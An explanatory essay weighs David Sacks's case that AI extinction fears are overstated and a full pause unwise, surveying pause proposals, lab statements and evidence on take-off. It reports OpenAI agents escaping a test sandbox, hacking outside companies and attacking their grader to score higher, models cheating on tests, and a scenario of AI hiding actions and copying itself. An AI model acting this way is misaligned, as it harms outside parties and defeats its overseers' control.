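# David Sacks's case that AI extinction risk is exaggerated and that a full pause would be a mistake

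## Who David Sacks is and what he was answering

David Sacks is an American venture capitalist, an early PayPal executive and a host of *All-In*, a podcast on technology, business and politics. Until March 2026 he was also the White House "AI and crypto czar", advising President Trump on both technologies. Since August 2025 he has argued in posts on X, podcasts and interviews that warnings of near-term human extinction from AI are exaggerated, and that companies should keep building more capable systems. He made the case most fully in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, called for slower development.

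Trump chose Sacks for the White House post in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). As a special government employee, he could keep working in private business but could serve the government for only 130 days. He did not serve them consecutively, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, so they were spread over more than a year. According to Reuters, he told Bloomberg Television on 26 March 2026 that his time was up and that he was moving to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

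Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Zeitzer, 2026, *White House Announces New Members of President’s Council on Science and Technology*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes him as chairing it, but the executive order behind the council provides for two co-chairs. Some outlets kept calling him a White House adviser or even the czar, probably because a senior presidential adviser had told Fox Business, for *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, that he would keep the job. An administration official and Sacks both said otherwise. So when he answered the AI companies in September, he was a former official who co-chaired an advisory body. The council makes recommendations and cannot license or stop an AI model. Almost all of its first 13 members were current or former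 chief executives of large technology companies, as Taylor (2026) noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members*.

### How AI is supposed to be able to end humanity

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 that means the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, general-purpose systems that write software, do research and carry out long tasks. Superintelligence would be AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people in the field expect that AI would get from one to the other through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those do the next round faster. If this loop sped up enough, there might be a rapid take-off, in which roughly human-level AI becomes superintelligent within a short time, probably at a single company.

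The extinction argument depends on misalignment as well as speed. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its makers intended. This can happen without anyone building a malicious machine, because developers reward a model for results and the model may learn to get them in ways they never wanted. OpenAI disclosed an example on 21 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a locked environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher.

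Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, has described how events might lead from there to extinction, in remarks that appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In his scenario, later systems learn to hide what they do, copy themselves and make themselves smarter. They become as good at biology as they already are at hacking, and they start inventing their own technology. Eventually they run automated factories whose robots build more factories and data centers, until the machines cover the continents and humans lose the competition for the planet. A separate danger is that people use AI to make a biological weapon, which wouldn't require the AI to disobey them.

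Some steps in Soares's argument are much better supported than others. Models already cheat and break rules to pass tests, but the self-replicating industry that no human can switch off, and the jump in intelligence that would have to come before it, are forecasts. Researchers' estimates of the risk are therefore rough. Fortune (2026), in a September report on a resignation at Anthropic, cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way such a disaster could happen. The survey is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how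 large the danger is.

### Four things that people call a pause

Much of the argument between Sacks and his opponents depends on how much his opponents want to stop, and "pause" can mean at least four different policies.

A full pause halts the training of more capable frontier models, in one country or in all of them. The best-known request for one came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked every lab to suspend training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no lab stopped, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a narrower ban with no end date, which would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.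 The Center for AI Safety counts more than 50,000 signers.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, uses the term to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. Training continues, but the next level arrives later. The line between pacing and a full pause is less clear than advocates of pacing tend to suggest, because a low enough limit kept in place for long enough amounts to a full pause.

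An approval regime forbids anyone to release a model, or in stricter versions to train one, until a public authority permits it. Depending on the authority's test, the effect on development can range from almost no delay to a complete stop if no model can pass. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

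In a voluntary slowdown, a company decides to slow down or stop for a while without a law or an agreement with its rivals. This has already happened on a small scale. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Felstead explains that under American law, a lab that pauses alone raises little antitrust concern, whereas a court may see a formal pact among competitors to stop developing products as an illegal restriction of output.

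The four terms overlap because "full pause" and "pacing" describe how much development slows, while "approval regime" and "voluntary slowdown" describe who decides. For example, a lab can voluntarily pause all development, and a government can pace development by withholding approval.

### From Anthropic's June text to Amodei's essay

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on how close the company thought it was to recursive self-improvement. They reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May. In 2024 the best Claude model could finish software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and by 2026 the best model could finish tasks that take 12 hours. Both figures require the model to succeed only half the time. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though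 Favaro and Clark conceded that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The models were weakest at judgment. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when a human researcher had gone down a wrong track and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion was better than the human's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. They worried that the occasional misalignment of present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

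Their request was modest next to that worry. They thought the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic expected to use the option itself only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, with some way to check that nobody was training in secret and an agreed rule for when to start again. No such system existed, but Anthropic promised to help develop one. It dismissed stopping alone, saying it would change little except who was in the lead. The headline on Nolan's report, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), nevertheless described the company as urging "a global pause on development". This conditional offer was the closest that any of the labs' proposals that summer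 came to a full pause.

Later coverage often includes a separate proposal from the same month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained that AI advances very quickly while political institutions barely move. He proposed a form of approval regime, as the title of Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) indicates. The government would have the power to block particular models but would not set a general speed for the industry.

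The Hugging Face break-in came to light on 21 July, and a week later employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

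SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,290, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

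Notebookcheck's headline is a little misleading, because the employees wanted the means to slow AI development put in place but did not yet ask Washington for a slowdown. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", signed while saying that he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary. Another OpenAI signer said he did not favor stopping. Others would have gone much further. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought that survival depended on a coordinated slowdown, and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban. They could all sign the letter because it did not say when to slow down. Soares, who wanted a plainer warning, called it "softpedaling" for much the same reason.

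On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected superhuman systems that could hack anything and gain real power and resources, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a line that Harici quotes. This claim about near-term extinction was more explicit than anything in the employees' letter. Coxon called on his colleagues to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling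 with our lives’* (2026). The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. Coxon told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that drew Sacks's fullest reply. Amodei wrote that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds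 of billions of dollars of damage. He expected the danger to grow after that if safeguards did not improve, but the harm he named for the coming year was far short of extinction.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify them. Amodei distinguished this plan from a halt, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because researchers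 could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of that time, but that they could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two. In November he followed up with principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day, writing that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In late July he had already told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, responded favorably too. By the next day Sacks had answered that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down whenever they liked, and that they should stop asking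 for an antitrust waiver and an approval regime.

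## What Sacks claims, and what he does not

Sacks gave at least two television interviews in the week after Amodei's essay. On 14 September he told CBS News "I think this is becoming a panic" and suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown. He also said that the companies building AI are responsible for making it safe, which CBS News used as the headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This second remark makes "panic" milder, because it implies that there is some danger and that people are overreacting to it rather than inventing it. Also on 14 September, Trump rejected calls for greater oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026).

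Two days later Sacks appeared on Laura Ingraham's Fox News show. *My interview with @IngrahamAngle last night* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the conservative forum Free Republic, describes a clip in which they seem to have talked mostly about who should regulate AI. The on-screen captions warned about "global elites" and mocked Senator Bernie Sanders for wanting an AI treaty with China. But Fox's producers write the captions, and SmokingJoe quotes nothing Sacks said, so the post is weak evidence of his views. Also on 16 September, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had suggested Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

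None of this tells us how likely Sacks thinks extinction is. For that, the best source is more than a year older.

### The risk he concedes

*AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* is an episode of Sacks's podcast, All-In, released on 31 May 2025, while he was AI czar. The hosts started from Amodei's prediction that AI would soon eliminate many office jobs. Sacks opened by saying that there were legitimate concerns about where AI might lead, including that it could become a superintelligence that grows beyond human control. About a quarter of an hour later, he said more explicitly that he saw "some nonzero risk of AI growing into a superintelligence that's beyond our control". He said he thought about it all the time and agreed that people should be concerned.

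He called this "X risk or existential risk", so strictly speaking, he conceded a risk of losing control. Extinction is one possible result of losing control, and someone who thinks humans might survive it would put the chance of extinction even lower.

Sacks thought it was very hard to put a percentage on existential risk, but he guessed that it was probably much lower than the chance of China winning the AI race, which he said might be 30 percent. That gives only a very loose upper limit. The typical researcher in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave 5 percent, which is also much lower than 30, so Sacks could accept that estimate without taking back anything he said on the podcast. His real disagreement is with people like Coxon, who treat the danger as both large and close.

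Sacks sounded more worried in 2024, before he entered government. He called AI a wonderful tool for the betterment of humanity, but described artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, as "a potential successor species".

Sacks complained on the podcast that people were hyping these concerns to a level that "there's simply no evidence for". As an example, he said Anthropic had alarmed people with a sample of what its model could tell a bioterrorist, and that the alarm helped bring about the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. He then said the sample had turned out not to be true, but didn't explain who had shown this or how. He immediately added that somebody might misuse AI to make a biological weapon one day. So he views biological weapons much as he views superintelligence, as a possible danger that isn't imminent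 and that people have oversold.

Sacks's co-hosts were more dismissive. Chamath Palihapitiya called the models of the time "exceptionally good autocomplete", and asked whether the people at Anthropic believed in the danger only when they were raising money. Sacks answered that he thought they believed it all the time, though they might time their press releases to suit the fundraising. In 2025, then, he thought the people giving the warnings were sincere and also had an ideological agenda. His later description of a resignation as "orchestrated" is a harsher charge, although a sincere person can also take part in a planned campaign.

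Sacks then turned to the danger he considers greatest, that governments will use AI to control everyone. He said it was the only one of these risks for which he had seen tangible evidence, citing a Black George Washington produced by Google's AI and President Biden's executive order on AI, which in his view tried to write diversity policies into the models. But getting from a slanted image generator to an Orwellian state takes several steps that nobody has observed, just as getting from a model that cheats on tests to human extinction does. Sacks seems to accept much thinner evidence for the danger that worries him most than for the one that worries his opponents.

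### Impossible, unlikely, not soon, or oversold

Someone who calls AI extinction risk exaggerated could mean that extinction from AI cannot happen, that it is unlikely, that it is unlikely any time soon, or that people with something to gain have overstated the risk. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

Sacks does not appear to have said that extinction is impossible. He came closest in December 2025, in The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025). Hewitt asked whether advanced civilizations inevitably destroy themselves with their own technology, and brought up Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Sacks laughed and said that this was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". But his next sentence, "We don't really see that happening right now", was a claim about the present. He went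 on to say that chatbots were like a better web search, with no mind of their own and no ability to give themselves an objective. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes a post from that August in which he made the same point about objectives.

In the same interview he said he was "not that worried" about AI being catastrophic and that people had taken the comparison with nuclear weapons too far. His reason was that AI is a consumer technology and the best models are the ones anyone can use on a phone. This is a good reason to expect AI to be useful and widespread, but little reason to expect it to be safe, since a dangerous technology is harder to control once everybody has it. Six months later Sacks himself described Mythos, one of Anthropic's frontier models, as "at the level of a cyber weapon", which is hard to reconcile with his consumer-technology argument.

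He does claim that the risk is unlikely to materialize, but only in the loose terms he used on the podcast. His plainest claim is about timing. On 8 June 2026 he told the Fox Business host Larry Kudlow that AI had become "the new climate change", an "imminent catastrophe" that people use to justify government intervention with very little evidence behind it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is not imminent could still expect it in twenty years, and Sacks has not said much about what he expects that far ahead.

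He also told Kudlow that "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it", but Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* does not report any example of evidence that would convince him. Six weeks later OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which changed Amodei's mind but evidently not Sacks's. He may regard it as a cybersecurity problem, a kind of danger he already took seriously in June. Without knowing what he would count as a sign of approaching loss of control, it is hard to say whether anything could change his view before control was actually lost.

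Sacks has consistently charged since the podcast that people oversell the risk. By November 2025 he was blaming public distrust of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). This charge is logically separate from his others, because people can exaggerate a real danger for money or power, and people with selfish motives can still be right.

Some of Sacks's allies are blunter. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, said in September 2026 that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and not based on science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. His remark covered only the next few years, and it does not show that Sacks shares his view. Sacks talks more often about "panic", "doomers" and "superintelligence" than about extinction.

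### What he has said about stopping

Sacks does not appear to have discussed a full pause in those words either. The nearest statement is in a 4 May 2026 headline on Fortune's *david sacks* page, which quotes him as saying that "Stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". This is a claim about economic cost, and its truth does not depend on how likely extinction is.

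In a talk about jobs, Sacks also compared attempts to hold AI back to "telling the tides to stop", according to Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to...*. He is objecting here that stopping AI is futile, which is different from saying that it is expensive. If nobody can stop AI, nobody can halt the economy by stopping it. The two remarks fit together best if he means an American pause, which would stop progress at home while the rest of the world carried on.

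Sacks argued on the podcast that if the United States were to "hobble" its own AI companies to remove every possibility of existential risk, it would probably lose the race, because China would not follow the same rules. This is a strong objection to a one-sided American halt that aims for zero risk, but no leading lab was asking for one. Anthropic's offer in June depended on its rivals stopping too, and Amodei's plan in September was not a halt.

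Sacks is most explicit in opposing an approval regime for AI. He told Kudlow that an "FDA for AI", named after the American agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them, could make the United States lose the AI race to China, because it was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". He made the same complaint in August about a "DMV for AI". In January he had gone further and blamed attitudes as well as rules. The title of Bove (2026), *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, summarizes that warning.

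He accepts some AI laws. He told Hewitt that Congress should pass a single federal framework, and that the administration would not challenge state laws on child safety or stop communities from refusing data centers. He objected to a patchwork of state rules, including California's law requiring developers to file reports on their models, because startups, unlike big companies, can't afford to comply.

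Sacks also does not oppose a voluntary slowdown. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented this answer as a challenge to companies that didn't mean what they said. Whatever his motive, the answer implies that he accepts slower development if the companies choose it and pay for it themselves.

### The argument laid out

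Sacks has made these points over more than a year, to different audiences and often in a sentence or two. The following reconstructs how they might form a single argument, but the order of the premises and the connections between them are not his.

1. The rapid take-off that forecasts of near-term extinction rely on has not happened.
2. The loudest warnings serve the interests of the people who give them.
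3. China would not stop if the United States did.
4. A pause would cost a great deal and would give the state dangerous power over AI.
5. AI companies can slow down by themselves, and legal liability and the market give them reasons to be careful.

Conclusion: the government should impose neither a full pause nor an approval regime.

The premises about take-off and motives concern the size of the risk. The other three concern what to do, and they would still matter if the risk were considerable. The argument is therefore less fragile than one in which each step depends on the last, but the premises are not equally important.

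If a rapid take-off began, the risk would be much larger than Sacks thinks. His conclusion might still hold, because an American halt could be pointless if China carried on. The fifth premise would be weaker, because liability works by making a company pay after it has done harm, which would be impossible after an extinction. A company would also have much less time to notice a problem and stop.

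Sacks's case changes very little if the premise about motives is false. Sincere people can be wrong about the future, and he already granted in 2025 that Anthropic's staff were sincere. The premise is a reason to give less weight to the warnings as testimony, but it doesn't weaken other evidence, such as the behavior of OpenAI's agents in July.

The China premise matters more. If China would agree to stop and other countries could verify that it had, the main objection to a joint pause would disappear. Sacks would then have to argue that the economic cost and the danger of state power outweigh whatever reduction in risk the pause achieved. If a pause did little economic damage and the state's role in it were limited, even a small risk might justify one, provided that the pause worked. And if companies cannot slow down by themselves because each fears the others, Sacks loses his alternative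 to a government pause, though that would not automatically make such a pause a good idea.

Two of the premises are also in tension. If every month of America's lead counts, a voluntary slowdown by two of its leading labs should worry Sacks nearly as much as a compulsory one, since China gains the same months either way. He might reply that other American companies would carry on and keep the lead, or that Anthropic and OpenAI were never going to slow down. But if other American companies would carry on, a voluntary slowdown would do little to reduce the risk, which is why the labs asked for coordination.

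Sacks's take-off premise is also in tension with the importance he gives the race. He agreed with Hewitt that the AI race has only a gold medal. When Hewitt asked whether the first country to make a breakthrough would gain an exponentially growing advantage, Sacks said this was possible, which is close to what people who expect a rapid take-off believe. He mostly avoids the contradiction by giving another reason why second place would be bad. He said that the country with the most developers and applications on its technology locks in the rest of the world, and its values then spread along with its products. This position is coherent, but it makes losing the race sound more like losing a very important market than like a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

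That difference affects the comparison he made on the podcast between a 30 percent chance of China winning and a much lower existential risk. He compared only the probabilities of the two outcomes, but a decision about a pause also depends on how bad each outcome would be and how much the pause would change its probability. Suppose a pause lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raised the chance of a Chinese victory by ten. Leaving other costs aside, the pause would be worthwhile if extinction were more than ten times as bad as a Chinese victory. Many people would say that it is. But if the dangerous work simply moved elsewhere, leaving the chance of extinction unchanged, the pause would not be worthwhile however bad extinction would be.

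The total size of the risk enters this calculation only as a limit on how much a pause could remove. So people can believe "the risk is small" without believing "a pause is a mistake", and vice versa. Amodei takes the danger very seriously and still rejects the pause proposed in 2023. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, well within what Sacks allows, could favor a pause if China took part and the pause removed most of that risk.

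## Whether the absence of a rapid take-off shows the risk is small

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks posted an assessment of AI on X titled "A best case scenario for AI?". It began "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He wrote that the people he calls doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Sacks thought the opposite was happening. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen, who liked GPT-5 but took it as evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian.

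The timing helped Sacks, because GPT-5 had disappointed many people who expected a big advance. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks superintelligence could easily kill everyone, argued that OpenAI had botched the launch and that officials in Washington were mistaking this for an end to progress. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5* that Sacks had been saying the same things since he joined the administration, so the new model can't have been what convinced him. That may be true, but it doesn't affect Sacks's argument, which depends on observations anyone can check.

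### What Sacks observed in August 2025

Sacks's first observation was that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", meaning they scored similarly on standard tests. This is evidence against a runaway because a model that improves itself also gets better at improving itself, so its maker's lead should keep growing. If several companies' models have similar scores, probably none of the companies has such a process running at full strength.

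Scores can bunch together for other reasons, though. When models get nearly everything on a test right, the best one has little room to stand out. The companies also use very similar methods. New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) agrees with Sacks, but adds that all the models occupy the same region of a much larger space of possible designs. If so, clustering shows that the companies share an approach, but not how far that approach can go or what would happen if one of them found a better one.

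Sacks also noticed that companies kept leapfrogging each other with new versions, "which shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He is right about a take-off that has already begun, but leapfrogging is also what one would expect beforehand. Once progress accelerates, the leader's advantage in capability can grow enormously even if its rivals fall no further behind in time. Suppose, as a simplification, that capability is a single quantity and that one company is always three months behind another. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI-run research cuts the doubling time to one month, the leader is eight times as capable, and at one week it is more than 8,000 times as capable. The capability gap in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the gap after an acceleration.

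Sacks observed that different models were developing strengths in personality, coding or math "as opposed to one model becoming all-knowing". A superintelligence would presumably be better than its rivals at everything, so this is some evidence that none existed, though hardly anyone thought otherwise. It is weak evidence about the future, because recursive self-improvement needs a model that is very good at AI research, not an all-knowing one, and a company that specializes in coding is moving in that direction.

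Finally, Sacks wrote that people still had to do much of the work. He said that models "must be heavily prompted", and that people must verify the output and repeat the process many times before the result is worth anything to a business. He borrowed the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's description of AI as "middle-to-middle" rather than end-to-end, because a human starts and finishes the job. Sacks added that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", which is the quantity a system is meant to maximize.

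Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, treated the need for human work as perhaps the most critical part of the post, which seems right. If a person has to check every step, AI research can't go much faster than people can check, and the person can also stop it. This limits both the speed of a take-off and the danger of losing control. Unlike clustering, the need for human work is something AI companies are trying very hard to eliminate.

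"The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change", Sacks wrote, and he thought the market might shrink to a few companies when the investment boom ended. He meant ordinary market concentration, not one company's AI improving itself until rivals could not catch up.

### What each kind of take-off would look like

Sacks's post leaves out a possibility between a rapid take-off and none. In a gradual take-off, AI takes over AI research bit by bit, progress speeds up over several years, and a number of companies may stay near the front throughout. If there is no take-off, AI remains a useful tool but doesn't make its own development much faster, and progress continues at an ordinary pace or levels off. The table shows roughly what we would expect to see in 2025 and 2026 under each scenario.

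| What to look at | Rapid take-off already under way | Gradual take-off | No take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leading models | Widens within months | Small, though it may widen later | Small |
| Companies overtaking each other | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Specialization | One model is best at everything | Some | Some, perhaps growing |
| Human prompting and checking | Almost disappears | Falls from year to year | Stays about the same |
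| Length of tasks AI can finish | Jumps to weeks or months | Rises, and rises faster over time | Rises slowly or levels off |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Nearly all | Grows steadily | Stays small or stops growing |

Clustering, leapfrogging and specialization are good evidence that no rapid take-off was under way in 2025. They can't distinguish a gradual take-off from no take-off, because all three would appear in either case. Only the amount of human prompting and checking can do that, but it must be measured at least twice, some time apart, and Sacks had only one measurement.

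A rapid take-off that starts in 2028, for example, is also missing from the table, since in 2025 and 2026 it would look like one of the other two. This affects how far anyone should revise their beliefs. Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone put the chance of a rapid take-off that year at 10 percent, and the chance of one in some later year at 30 percent. When 2025 passes without one, the 10 percent drops out, and the 30 percent rises to about 33 because the remaining possibilities have to add up to 100. The absence of a take-off in 2025 makes a later one less likely only if we also learned something in 2025 about how hard a take-off is.

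The absence of a rapid take-off moved some people who work on AI risk a little in Sacks's direction that month. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) compares actual progress with what very fast progress might have looked like. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, so it has no obvious reason to play the danger down. The measure comes from METR, which tests models on software tasks and estimates how long the tasks they can finish would take a skilled person. Very fast progress might have meant that by the middle of 2025 models could finish eight-hour tasks half the time. Actual progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster, even though companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. The author concluded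 that AGI before 2029 now seemed "substantially less likely". Sacks was therefore attacking a prediction that some people had taken seriously.

### Why critics did not think the danger had passed

Mowshowitz also changed his view slightly. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he considered GPT-5 strong evidence against very rapid scenarios but only weak evidence that progress would be slower in general. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so much of the improvement had already reached the public in stages. It had also built GPT-5 to be cheap and fast for hundreds of millions of users, rather than as intelligent as possible. He thought progress might still stall, perhaps indefinitely, but that it was "crazy" to claim to know that AGI wasn't coming soon.

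He also quoted Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, who thought that chatbots were starting to top out while the automation of AI research was steadily improving, and that it was "a mistake" to confuse the two. McAleer expected this phase to be harder to follow from outside. If he was right, Sacks was looking for a take-off in the wrong place. It would begin in the research departments of a few companies, and the scores of the models they sell might show it late or not at all. Mowshowitz also argued that a company with an exceptional research model might prefer not to release it, since rivals could use it and copy what they learned from it.

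Sacks could reasonably ask how anyone would show that a hidden take-off was not happening, since a danger that outsiders can't see is hard to argue about. But this reply could be tested in practice, because AI companies have since published figures on how much of their own work AI does, and low figures would have counted against it.

A larger objection is that one can expect extinction without expecting a single leader or a sudden jump. Soares's scenario of machines that build their own industry could take several years and involve systems from several companies. It does require that the systems pursue the wrong things and that people fail to correct them in time. A slow take-off ends with the same superintelligence as a fast one. The extra time to notice and fix problems is valuable, but only if people use it.

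Sacks has an answer to part of this. He quoted Srinivasan's expectation of "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" rather than one dominant AI that turns everybody into paperclips. (In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world for material.) Sacks wrote that five American companies, which he didn't name, were competing at the frontier. Lichtenberg counted eight candidates. As long as no company is far ahead, none can use AI to dominate the others, and a government that wants to control people through AI has to deal with several companies instead of one.

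This is a good argument against the risk that a company or a government seizes power, but a much weaker one against the risk of misalignment. A balance of power between pairs of humans and AIs protects humans only if the human in each pair is in charge, and the dispute is about whether humans will stay in charge. If the companies use the same recipe, as New Savanna suggests, their systems may well have the same faults, and five systems with the same fault can't be relied on to check one another. Competition also gives any one company more to lose by stopping to fix a problem. In July 2026, Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be safer if they slowed down together but any lab that slows down alone may lose.

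None of this shows that one dominant AI would be better. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 interview with Mowshowitz, compares the dangers of one dominant system with those of many, and its title suggests that neither is an attractive choice. The title of an earlier Cognitive Revolution interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* (2025), pairs slower progress with danger from reinforcement learning (RL). Someone can therefore accept everything Sacks observed, expect superintelligence to take longer as a result, and remain just as worried about what happens when it arrives.

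### What happened by December 2026

In the sixteen months after the post, the observations about competition held up well and the one about human work did not.

In December 2026, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close in ability. Anyone who expected one company to be far ahead by now was wrong, and Sacks deserves credit for saying so when it was less clear. But the public models were no longer the best ones. In April, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Mowshowitz had described this kind of withholding the year before, although Anthropic held the model back because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands, not because it feared helping its rivals.

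The share of code that AI writes has risen a great deal. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That was much too early, and at the time of Sacks's post it would have been fair to cite the prediction as lab hype. But the direction was right. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's own code, although this figure comes from a company that is unusually keen on its own product. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond called the situation a weak form of recursive self-improvement. He thought several American companies were close to automating the whole process, from designing training data to testing the finished model.

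The share of code written by AI is evidence for a gradual take-off rather than none, but it is an imperfect measure of research. Writing code is only part of the work, and a person who used to write programs may now spend the day deciding which ones the AI should write and reading the code it produces. Favaro and Clark's own tests showed that Claude was still weak at improving on researchers' good decisions. If AI research is limited by choosing what to try next, AI could write 99 percent of a company's code without a take-off.

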